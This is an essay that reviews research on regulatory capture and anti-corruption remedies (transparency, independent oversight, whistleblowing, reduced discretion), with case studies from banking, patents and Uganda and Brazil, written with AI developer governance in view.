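# Which anti-corruption tools resist regulatory capture, and what this implies for governing AI developers

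## What is regulatory capture, and how does it differ from bribery?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator, or the rules it applies, comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, and its usual illegal forms are bribery and embezzlement. The two overlap when a factory pays an inspector every year to ignore its emissions, because the inspector is corrupt and the factory has captured its inspection. But an agency can come to serve an industry without anyone breaking a law, and an official can take a single bribe in an agency that otherwise does its job.

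Anti-corruption work relies on four main tools. Transparency means publishing what firms and officials do. Independent oversight assigns checking to someone the firm or official does not control. Whistleblower protection shields insiders who report wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Reduced discretion replaces an official's judgment with a fixed rule. Governments have begun to apply these tools to the companies that train the most capable AI models. But most experiments on the tools measured bribery and embezzlement, and it is far from clear that the results apply to capture by lawful influence.

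### From Stigler to a stricter definition

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it then operates mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, control over who may enter the market, action against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers), and price-fixing with the force of law. Cash is often the least attractive because newcomers can claim a share. Stigler used this to explain why the powerful oil industry had import quotas, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, instead of a subsidy that existing refiners would have had to share with every new entrant. Control over entry avoids this problem by keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, had not allowed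 a single new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also tested the idea on truck weight limits, which every US state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. He found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana tied their limits directly to competition with the railroads. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, and so did not compete with the railroad, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

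Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although hardly anyone now discusses capture without mentioning the article. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The more serious problem is Stigler's view that one should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that such reasoning risks tautology, because every regulation redistributes income and anyone who looks for winners will find some.

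Later writers therefore tried to define the term, some more strictly than others. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), gives a broad definition in which capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. That would include a firm persuading a regulator to drop a bad rule. Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly, requiring that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To support a claim of capture under their definition, one must give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and that industry action plausibly caused a good part of the shift. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues,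 similarly requires a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it.

Carpenter and Moss concede that this high standard may miss real cases. They think proof of industry intent and action remains elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American case that comes closest to meeting it. The standard's other weakness is the difficulty of determining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works reasonably well when an agency fails to enforce its statute, but doesn't help when the industry shaped the statute itself.

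An industry can capture the making of rules, as the railroads did if Stigler was right about truck weights, or it can capture enforcement, so that an agency applies good rules weakly. Corruption in carrying out rules is called administrative corruption, and it is what most of the experiments measure. Capture can also reduce regulation. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. They give a plausible example of two US banking regulators that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised.

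Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. In the same book's conclusion, they argue that recent evidence no longer supports the older view of capture as all-or-nothing. If they are right, a remedy can be worth having even if it only reduces capture.

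### How firms influence an overseer

An overseer, such as a regulator, an auditor or an inspector, is a person or body whose job is to check a firm or an official. Firms can influence overseers in several ways.

The crudest way to influence a regulator is with money. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes cash bribes to regulators as feasible but not common. Money more often goes to elected politicians with influence over the agency. Its example is defense contractors' contributions to members of the congressional committees responsible for defense spending.

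Carpenter and Moss consider the hope of a future job more pervasive. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, left for a senior post at the cable company Comcast, a little over a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions. They use the case as both an example and a warning, because capture is plausible here but nobody has proved it. Researchers have since tried to measure how this "revolving door" between regulators and industry affects decisions.

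A third route is control of information. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that, on digital platforms and AI, those experts are dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer.

The last is a shared outlook, or "cultural capture", a term Carpenter and Moss take from the legal scholar James Kwak. After years of dealing with an industry, a regulator may start to think as the industry does and find it hard to imagine another approach. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He predicted that the older such a commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is evidence only that one interested observer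 expected capture, though writers have quoted it for decades as proof that capture happened.

Most methods of regulatory capture are legal. Campaign contributions, expert advice and friendships usually break no law, and neither does a job offer unless someone can tie it to a favor. Even some gifts are legal. Laffont and Tirole mention a US Defense Department directive that permitted gratuities between personal friends. Wei and colleagues exclude bribes and private threats from their discussion of US AI policy because they consider these less relevant there.

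Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, instead classes bribery, threats to deny reappointment and promises of a later career as corruption rather than capture. There is a case for this distinction, but it makes remedies harder to judge. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that economists often view bribes and promised jobs as substitutes. A reformer who counts only bribes could therefore eliminate them and report success even as job offers increased.

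### When a corrupt deal pays

The standard model of a corruptible overseer, from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), has three parties: an agent who does some work, a supervisor who can see how well the agent does it, and a principal who sees less and depends on the supervisor's report. In regulation these are the firm, the overseer and the public (or the legislature acting for it). If the supervisor can get nothing from the agent, the principal can simply pay the supervisor a flat salary, which creates no reason to lie. Once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor, a flat salary is not enough, because the supervisor earns no more by telling the truth.

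Laffont and Tirole apply this to a monopoly that knows whether its costs are low or high, while Congress does not. The regulatory agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and say that the search failed. A low-cost firm gains when the agency does this, because an uninformed Congress pays the firm more than it needs, and the firm can pass part of the gain to the agency. To prevent the deal, Congress has to make hiding proof cost the agency more than the firm is willing to pay it. Congress can pay the agency extra for revealing that a firm has low costs. It can also reduce what the firm gains from concealment, which is the remedy Laffont and Tirole stress, although this weakens incentives to cut costs and raises prices. No bribe takes place in their solution, but the public still pays for preventing one. The absence of detected bribes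 is therefore poor evidence that an industry has no influence over its regulator.

Rival lobbies do not necessarily cancel each other out. When Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who want less output to their model, both groups have reasons to keep Congress uninformed, and the distortions add up.

A cruder version of the model is enough for comparing remedies. A corrupt deal is possible when

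*G* > *p* × *q* × *s*

*G* is what the firm gains if the overseer looks away, *p* the chance that someone discovers the deal, *q* the chance that discovery leads to punishment, and *s* the size of the overseer's loss if it does. The right-hand side is the least the overseer would accept, and *G* is the most the firm would pay. (This ignores any penalty on the firm. It also treats a dollar spent by the firm as a dollar in the overseer's pocket, whereas Laffont and Tirole assume that covert transfers lose value on the way.)

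Suppose a factory can save $500,000 by skipping a filter, and an inspector has to certify that the filter is there. A false certification has a 10% chance of being discovered, half of all discoveries end in punishment, and punishment would cost the inspector $2 million in lost pay and pension. The inspector's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $100,000, so any bribe between $100,000 and $500,000 leaves both sides better off.

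Transparency and whistleblowers raise *p*. If they triple it to 30%, the expected loss rises to $300,000 and the deal still pays. Independent oversight can also raise *p*, by adding someone who looks, and it raises *q* if the people who decide on punishment do not answer to the factory's friends. Raising *q* from 50% to 90% with *p* still at 10% increases the expected loss to only $180,000. Both changes together increase it to $540,000, which is more than the factory has to offer. Reduced discretion lowers the value of the inspector's judgment to the factory. If a fixed rule requires the filter and a meter records whether it is running, the judgment that remains might be worth only $80,000, and the deal fails even with *p* and *q* at their original values.

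The three terms multiply, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. For example, publishing everything has no effect on an official whom nobody will punish.

None of the four tools mainly targets *s*, though pay can. Olken's *Corruption Lecture 2* sets out Becker and Stigler's 1974 model, in which an official caught taking a bribe loses the job and falls back on the next-best wage. To keep the official honest, the job must pay more than the alternative by (1 − *p*)/*p* times the bribe. With a 10% chance of detection, that is nine times the bribe, which is a lot to pay every official to make up for weak detection. Raising the fine on the factory is not an easy solution either. Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* shows that bribery weakens deterrence, since a bribe costs less than the penalty it avoids, and that the state may be unable to make up the difference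 with heavier penalties for the original offense. The fine that the factory escapes is part of *G* in the inequality.

In the model, the revolving door has a high *p*, because a job at a regulated firm is rarely secret. But *q* is close to zero because, as Tirole observes, a contractor can always claim that it hired the official for his talent. More publicity by itself will not raise *q*.

### Where the model stops

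Anti-bribery tools target a deal between an official and a company, but capture can happen without one. A regulator who has absorbed the industry's views, or who relies on the industry's figures because there are no others, may sincerely believe that the decision is right. There is then no hidden payment for an investigator to find and no offense for a whistleblower to report. Disclosure might still help by showing that all the evidence came from one side, but someone else then has to produce better evidence. A fixed rule limits the damage that a biased official can do case by case, but it also gives the industry a stronger reason to influence whoever writes the rule.

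The principal, meaning the legislature that oversees the regulator, can also be captured. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants the best for society, but they admit that this oversimplifies, since interest groups also influence its members. A legislature captured by the industry may leave a captured regulator alone or punish an honest one.

### Three tests of a remedy

A tool that works against petty bribery could fail against a rich industry for several reasons, which are best tested separately. The first test is whether the tool still works when the overseer is tempted. Many checks look good as long as the checker is honest, but an outside auditor is another overseer who can also be tempted. Tirole suggests using outside auditors and keeping relationships short so that favors have less time to build up, but concedes that a special police force to watch the police does not solve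 everything.

The second test is whether the tool survives retaliation. Carpenter and Moss list threats among the mechanisms of capture. A regulator who would like to serve the public backs off because the industry can retaliate politically or in court. If the factory inspector has an expected loss of $120,000 in career damage from being honest and $100,000 from being dishonest, the inspector will go along without any payment. Retaliation can also target the tool itself, through a budget cut, a dismissal or a lawsuit against the person who spoke up.

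Finally, the wrongdoing must not simply move elsewhere (displacement). *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) reviews the evidence and finds that corruption responds to incentives, but that anti-corruption policies often become less effective as officials find other ways to profit. A study that counts only the kind of wrongdoing a policy targets, over a short period, tends to miss this. Displacement is probably a worse problem with capture, because a legal consulting contract may replace the bribe.

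## How is capture measured, and how strong is the evidence on remedies?

A captured regulator has no reason to admit it and may not even know it, so researchers must infer capture from other evidence. The most direct method is to compare an overseer's report with an independent measurement of the same thing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, researchers used unannounced repeat measurements, called backchecks, to check pollution at factories that private auditors had already inspected. This method works for pollution because it has a true value that can be measured, but no instrument can measure how strict a bank examiner should be.

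Researchers can look for capture by comparing two regulators that apply the same rules to the same firm. If one is consistently more lenient, the firm's own condition is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can also follow officials' careers and check whether those officials treated their future employers better than other firms.

Many cross-country studies rely instead on perception indices, such as the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which scores countries on how corrupt experts and business people believe them to be. These scores are poor evidence that a remedy works. U4's *What works in anti-corruption*, a literature review from a Norwegian research center, describes Chen and Ganapati's meta-analysis of 56 publications, which found that transparency reduced corruption slightly, but mainly in CPI scores and not in objective measures. A government that publishes its budget may only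 look less corrupt. People asked about corruption are also likely to think of bribes, so an index could easily miss an industry that gets the rules it wants through lawful lobbying.

### One bank, two supervisors

The cleanest comparison of two regulators comes from American banking. Under a 1994 law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The bank does not choose which supervisor examines it. After each examination, the supervisor rates the bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns), and a worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium.

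*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made more of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, probably the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgment.

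Correlational evidence suggests that the gap did not arise because federal supervisors were too harsh. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed. For each standard deviation by which federal supervisors had been tougher than state supervisors on a particular bank, that bank was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. Banks' lending also grew no more slowly under federal supervision, although excessive strictness might have slowed it.

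Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state supervisors were more lenient. Concern for the local economy had the most support as an explanation. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by about 50%. States that spent less of their budget on training examiners were also more lenient. The study found no support for corruption as the explanation, and a state's record of corruption convictions did not predict how lenient its supervisors were. The revolving door did not seem to explain the leniency either, since supervisors were stricter in states where more examiners went on to jobs in finance.

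The revolving-door result is weaker than it looks because the paper uses the same figure, the share of examiners who later found jobs in finance, to measure both examiners' quality and the revolving door. If good examiners are both stricter and easier to employ, their strictness could hide other examiners' favors to banks. State supervisors were also especially lenient toward large banks. This might be capture, since state agencies depend on fees that rise with a bank's size, whereas the two federal agencies charge nothing for these examinations. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that large banks might also get leniency because they employ more local people or are harder to understand.

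American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. More fundamentally, the method measures only the gap between two regulators, so it would miss capture that affected both equally. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that industry action caused the shift. By that standard, the gap is good evidence of uneven enforcement but only weak evidence of capture.

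The 1994 law also allowed a rough test of a remedy. Before alternation began, both supervisors had examined these banks in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues matched the banks with similar ones whose supervision did not change, and found that ratings became more lenient once the tougher supervisor examined them only every other cycle.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

Tracking officials' careers gives more direct evidence of motive. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied the examiners who decide which inventions receive a US patent. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The examiner and the law firm know each other's names, and the examiner's supervisor usually approves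 decisions with little checking. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners cannot help a firm by picking its easiest cases.

Across about 1.02 million applications, patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure adjusts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's success rate with other examiners. Other inventors' patents later cited the patents examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions from these firms.

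An examiner who admires a firm's work might grant its patents and later apply for a job there without trading one for the other. To test this explanation, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that could have hired an examiner but never did. Examiners who left were also lenient toward other firms in their eventual employer's postal code, by 5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the employer itself. This would make sense if they knew where they wanted to live but not which firms would have a vacancy. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who left also granted more patents to firms near their old university, whose location is a good predictor of where they would look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

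Admiration for one firm doesn't easily explain all of this, and the study is probably the best direct evidence that the hope of a job makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal.

### Favors or skill?

Industry might also hire regulators because they are good at their jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators to compare the timing of departures with severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if regulators win jobs by going easy on banks. Under the researchers' alternative explanation, "regulatory schooling", regulators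 learn complicated rules and banks pay for that knowledge. The public can still lose under this theory, because regulators gain from making the rules more complicated than they need to be.

Lucca and colleagues describe their test as somewhat naive. It uses totals for each state and year, so it can't detect an examiner who went easy on one bank. A crackdown may also make banks want to hire anyone who knows the regulator, including examiners who had been lenient. They warned against treating the finding as conclusive in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

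Later studies have not settled the question. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang find that regulators who move between government and industry enforce more strictly than their colleagues. Miller and Curry (2026) find that federal prosecutors who later leave for private practice are more lenient toward corporate defendants than those who stay. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, by Shive and Forster, found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day the firms announced hiring a former regulator, but investors might have valued either the regulator's expertise or their influence.

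The prospect of an industry job could make regulators lenient to please employers or strict to impress them. Average strictness is poor evidence of which is happening, since a regulator could be tough on everyone except likely employers. A better test is whether leniency follows particular firms and grows when they are hiring, as it did among patent examiners. Another good test is to make the outside job harder to get. Strictness should then rise if regulators were being lenient to please employers, and fall if they were being strict to impress them.

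Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) ran this test in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*. US law bars senior federal employees from contacting their former agency on its business for a year after leaving, but only if their salary exceeded a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was exempt until 2013. After the restriction took effect there in 2014, SEC attorneys paid above the threshold increased their enforcement activity. This supports the capture explanation, though in only one agency.

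Each reading could be right for different jobs. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice, so doing a favor carries little risk. An official who wins a famous case against a bank may get job offers because of it.

### How much evidence is there on remedies?

Direct studies of capture mostly measure it and seldom test remedies. Evidence on remedies therefore has to come from anti-corruption research, where it is thin. U4 looked for studies published from 2021 to 2025 that tested whether an intervention reduced corruption, and found 55. Of these, 20 found significant effects, 29 found effects only under limited conditions, 3 found no significant effect, and 3 found that the intervention made corruption worse.

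Of the 55, 12 concerned technology, mainly online government services. Two concerned limits on discretion, both in government purchasing, and only one concerned whistleblowing. None of U4's 18 categories covers restrictions on officials' later jobs.

These totals do not establish 49 successes out of 55. U4 gave priority to well-cited journal articles and prominent organizations, which may favor positive results, and it did not check each study's statistics. It also describes its sorting as imprecise. The studies with significant effects include a bribery game played by students, with a sample of 76, and several country comparisons based on perception indices.

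Hanna and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Corruption Policy*, were far more selective, keeping only 14 of the nearly 6,300 papers they screened on small-scale measures in developing countries. They concluded that monitoring and incentives can reduce corruption, at least in the short term. They found weaker evidence for decentralization and called for more research on long-term effects. U4 accepted case studies, correlations and project evaluations, so the increase from 14 studies to 55 does not mean that good evidence quadrupled.

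A review for the US Agency for International Development was less encouraging. Eisinger and Price (2023), in *Agency Learning Priority*, found that anti-corruption programs had had limited impact. They attribute this partly to short programs, weak political will and the difficulty of targeting the forms of corruption that matter most.

### What carries over from bribery to capture

Most trials concern petty or administrative corruption, such as a bribe to a clerk or a supplier who delivers too few school meals. Many were laboratory experiments in which participants played a bribery game for small sums. These games can isolate cause and effect well, but a student playing an official doesn't have to protect a career or please a minister.

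Capture is also slower than bribery. Researchers can count bribes in a trial lasting a year or two, but they will probably miss a rule that shifts in an industry's favor over a decade. Eisinger and Price cite a World Bank estimate that countries need 27 years on average to bring even ordinary corruption under reasonable control. And because capture is political, the people who would have to adopt a remedy may benefit from the problem. U4 summarizes a study which found that 27 anti-corruption and rule-of-law measures the European Union required of Hungary brought some incremental improvement but failed to address systemic corruption.

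Findings about overseers' incentives should still carry over, because they don't depend on anyone committing a crime. An auditor who fears losing a client has a reason to be lenient even if the client never mentions leaving. Similarly, patent examiners favored nearby firms that never hired them.

Displacement should carry over too, and there is evidence of it where the influence is lawful. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found 33 agencies where salaries clustered just below the threshold for the post-employment restriction. They estimate that about half the staff in these agencies respond to the prospect of outside jobs, accepting $6,400 less in pay to stay below the threshold. At the SEC, the clustering began only in 2014, when the restriction started to apply there. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same behavior among congressional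 staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by former staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Firms adapt as well. When US guidance discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted companies, closely supervised banks complied, but some of the risk moved to nonbank lenders, according to research cited in Charles-Cadogan's *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026).

Deterrence by fines is much less likely to carry over to capture. Recent evidence is limited even for ordinary corruption: U4's review included four studies of sanctions, and only one found a clear effect. Fines also apply only when someone breaks a rule. Violating the federal post-employment rule can bring up to five years in prison, but an official whose pay stays a dollar below the rule's threshold has not violated it.

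Checking the decisions themselves may be more promising. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model built from their estimates to simulate different policies. Extending the restriction from one year to two reduced leniency by only 0.5%. Doubling the chance that a lenient regulator is caught and reprimanded reduced it by 50%, but also reduced the supply of people willing to work in government by 4.1%. The simulation assumes that somebody in authority wants to catch lenient regulators.

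## Does publishing information prevent capture?

Disclosure appeals to reformers partly because it seems to work even when no one in authority wants to catch wrongdoing. If the facts are public, a journalist, a rival or an angry parent can catch it instead.

Publishing information prevents capture only if four conditions hold. The published facts must be the ones that would reveal the problem. Someone must read and understand them. That reader must be able to act, by complaining, suing, voting or withholding money. Finally, the action must lead to a penalty that the official or the firm cares about. In the inequality from the first section, the first two conditions determine *p*, the chance of discovery, and the last two determine *q*, the chance that discovery leads to punishment. If each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, wrongdoing would lead to a penalty only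 24% of the time.

### School grants in Uganda

The best-known success is a newspaper campaign in Uganda. In the mid-1990s the central government paid district governments a grant for each primary school pupil, which they were supposed to pass on to schools for costs other than wages. A survey of 250 schools found that in 1995 the average school received 24% of its grant and the median school nothing. Local officials and politicians kept most of the money. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) calls this "capture", but uses the word for the diversion of funds, not for a regulator serving an industry.

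The government responded by publishing its monthly transfers to each district in the national newspapers and their local-language editions. By 2001 the average school received 82% of its grant, although about 30% of schools still got less than two-thirds of theirs.

To find out whether the newspapers had caused this, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant formula and the timing of payments, and their schools recovered more of the money. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a head teacher's knowledge raised the share of the grant reaching the school by 44 percentage points. A replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced diversion and increased enrollment, but could not support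 the original conclusion that pupils also learned more.

Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that information mattered but objects that much else changed at the same time. Districts had been receiving the school money as part of a lump sum, with no duty to account for it separately, and the government replaced this with separate conditional grants. In 1997 it abolished tuition fees for up to four children per family, which brought in 2.6 million more pupils and made parents across the country aware that the government was now paying. Foreign donors also attached conditions to their support, including that three-quarters of schools receive at least half of their non-wage allocation. Reinikka and Svensson had suggested in 2004 that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement. They later dropped the figure, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had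 become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

The newspapers' share of the improvement looks smaller in a simpler comparison. Schools with access to a newspaper improved by about 14 percentage points more than schools without, while the average improvement was 58 points. The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of publicity, since radio and public notice boards also carried information about the grants, but the other reforms could still explain much of the improvement.

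Hubbard also calculates that the amount of money diverted fell by only 12% after inflation, because the total grant had grown from about 8 billion to 39 billion Ugandan shillings. This is less damaging than it sounds, because officials would have taken about 30 billion shillings in 2001 if they had kept taking 78% of the grant, and they actually took about 7 billion. Something restrained them, though nobody can say how much of that restraint was due to the newspapers.

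In some places the facts were public but nobody could act on them. Hubbard cites an evaluation of a related grant for school buildings, which found that disclosure worked only in communities "literate and assertive enough to act when abuse was revealed". Very poor communities could be bought off. Some head teachers with high status in their communities kept misappropriating funds, often with district officials.

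### Audit results and local radio in Brazil

In Uganda, the central government and its donors wanted the money to arrive and could put pressure on the districts. In Brazil, voters punished corrupt mayors. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by lottery and publishing the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 municipalities whose first-term mayors could run again in 2004. It compared places audited before the election with places audited afterwards that had the same number of corrupt violations, such as rigged purchasing or inflated invoices. Only voters in the first group could have learned of the violations from the audits before they voted.

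On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election, because the effect depended on what the auditors found. Two violations reduced that chance by 7 percentage points, and three reduced it by almost 14. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and to have punished only mayors who were more corrupt than that.

Someone also had to publicize the reports. Few Brazilians in small towns read newspapers, and their main source of local political news was AM radio, which about a third of municipalities had. In a municipality with one local station, two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points instead of 7, while a clean report raised it by 17. Rival candidates also had a motive to spread the findings. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger publicized the audit report with pamphlets and a large screen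 downtown, and won by 200 votes.

A Ugandan experiment on publishing local politicians' performance suggests that this motive matters. According to *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*, a brief from the research network EGAP, publication works only if it comes early enough for politicians to improve or for challengers to enter the race, and only if the seat isn't too safe.

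Regulators probably don't face the same pressure. Voters don't elect bank examiners, and a voter who dislikes a weak emissions rule has to weigh it against everything else the government does.

### A small average effect

Averaged over many studies, the effect of transparency looks much weaker than in Uganda or Brazil. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Chen and Ganapati's *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?* (2023), found only a slight reduction, mainly in perceived corruption. Their working version, *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018), gives an average correlation of −0.022 across 450 estimates. Chen and Ganapati interpret this as a 2.2% fall in corruption when transparency doubles, but a correlation doesn't convert into percentages that way. Taken at face value, the correlation means transparency accounts for about 0.05% of the variation in corruption.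 A single study has 42% of the weight in the average, and without it the correlation is still tiny, at −0.048.

This average combines very different policies, from freedom of information laws to online government services. It is also weak evidence about the last link in the chain, because only 14 of the 450 estimates considered whether elections and courts could hold officials accountable. The effect was larger in those 14, but that is a small number to rely on.

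A transparency law may also go largely unimplemented. Mungiu-Pippidi (2022), in *Transparency and corruption*, checked what 129 countries made available online and found a wide gap between law and practice. Countries that were more transparent in practice had less corruption, even on objective measures. Low corruption could be the cause of the transparency, since a government with little to hide can publish more easily.

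The policy closest to regulating a rich industry is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which governments and companies publish what companies pay for oil, gas and minerals. Chen and Ganapati found no sign that it worked better than freedom of information laws, and they cite earlier research that found it had little effect on corruption. U4's review found no recent studies of whether two other popular measures, registers of company owners and declarations of officials' assets, reduce corruption. It found two studies on publishing government contract data, one of which found that corruption increased.

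*The limits of transparency in reducing corruption* (Parra, Muñoz Herrera and Palacio, 2021) offers one explanation for weak results. In its laboratory game, some participants managed a public budget in a setting that allowed both embezzlement and bribery. More precise information about the budget's size reduced embezzlement, by roughly 10 percentage points according to an earlier version, *The limits of transparency as a means of reducing corruption* (2019), but had no significant effect on bribery. When the information was vague, managers who had invested little could act as if they had been unlucky and received a small budget. Precise figures removed that excuse, but knowing the size of a budget does not help anyone spot a bribe. Similarly, a regulator's published accounts would not reveal that its staff were hoping for jobs in the industry.

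### When exposure punishes the wrong people

Publication also informs people who want to punish good behavior. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested how publishing information affects legislators in Vietnam, a single-party state. They worked with the online newspaper VietnamNet to build web pages for 144 of the National Assembly's 463 delegates, chosen at random. The pages carried debates, scorecards and transcripts of the sessions in which delegates question ministers.

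The pages had no effect on average. But where internet subscriptions reached about 8%, as in Vietnam's two major cities, delegates with a page asked fewer questions and criticized ministers over 12% less than other delegates did. Delegates with a page were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. The country's political elite had declined to renominate some of them and moved others to districts that were harder to win. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had turned against these delegates.

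Anderson (2013), in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank reply, disputes this reading. He argues that the same results predict a positive, though statistically insignificant, effect of transparency for more than 80% of delegates, and that delegates with and without pages differed before the experiment began. These are good reasons not to conclude that transparency generally silences legislators. But the disagreement is mostly about how common the problem is, and the mechanism could easily apply to regulators. A public record of each official's decisions helps the public identify lenient officials, but it also helps the industry identify strict ones. If the industry influences reappointments, publishing the record could put strict officials' jobs at greater risk.

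### How a firm gets around disclosure

A regulated firm often produces the figures it has to publish, which lets it choose what to measure. The factory in the first section could publish an accurate average of its emissions for the year without mentioning the nights when it switched the filter off. An AI developer that had to publish its own safety tests could choose tests that its models were likely to pass.

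A firm can also gain control over a regulation by giving the regulator excessive information, which Wagner (2010) calls "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. US law requires agencies to consider everything that anyone submits about a proposed rule, without limiting the amount. An industry with enough lawyers and engineers can therefore keep sending studies, letters and petitions until the agency's staff have no time to develop their own view. Groups with less money drop out because they can't keep up, which leaves fewer people to challenge weak arguments.

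Wagner argues that information capture works even on officials who are determined to resist it, and that it can happen when firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone. She blames the lack of any filter on submissions, not openness itself. Bagley argues more broadly in *The Procedure Fetish* that the procedures American lawyers rely on to prevent capture help less than lawyers assume, and can make capture worse.

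Some influence happens before the public part of rulemaking begins. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) traced a complete set of 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Before the EPA published a proposal and opened it to formal public comment, industry groups had on average 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Senator Elizabeth Warren has used the figure to criticize the process, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, disputed her criticism in *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. The ratio is probably that high because public interest groups rarely made contact at all, and contact doesn't prove influence. But an agency that has heard almost entirely from one side may have settled much of a rule before anyone else sees a draft.

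Governments have tried to make such contacts visible with registers of lobbyists, and lobbyists have responded by leaving the registers. In the United States, the number of registered lobbyists began to fall in 2008, after a 2007 law tightened the rules. President Obama then restricted registered lobbyists' access to government jobs, which gave them another reason not to register. His former White House counsel, Bob Bauer, defended the policy by pointing out that the fall had started earlier, but conceded that lobbyists "don't want to be lobbyists anymore, at least in name" (quoted in the Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady*, 2014). The foundation, which campaigned for open government, found that the Department of Justice had little interest in investigating people who failed to register.

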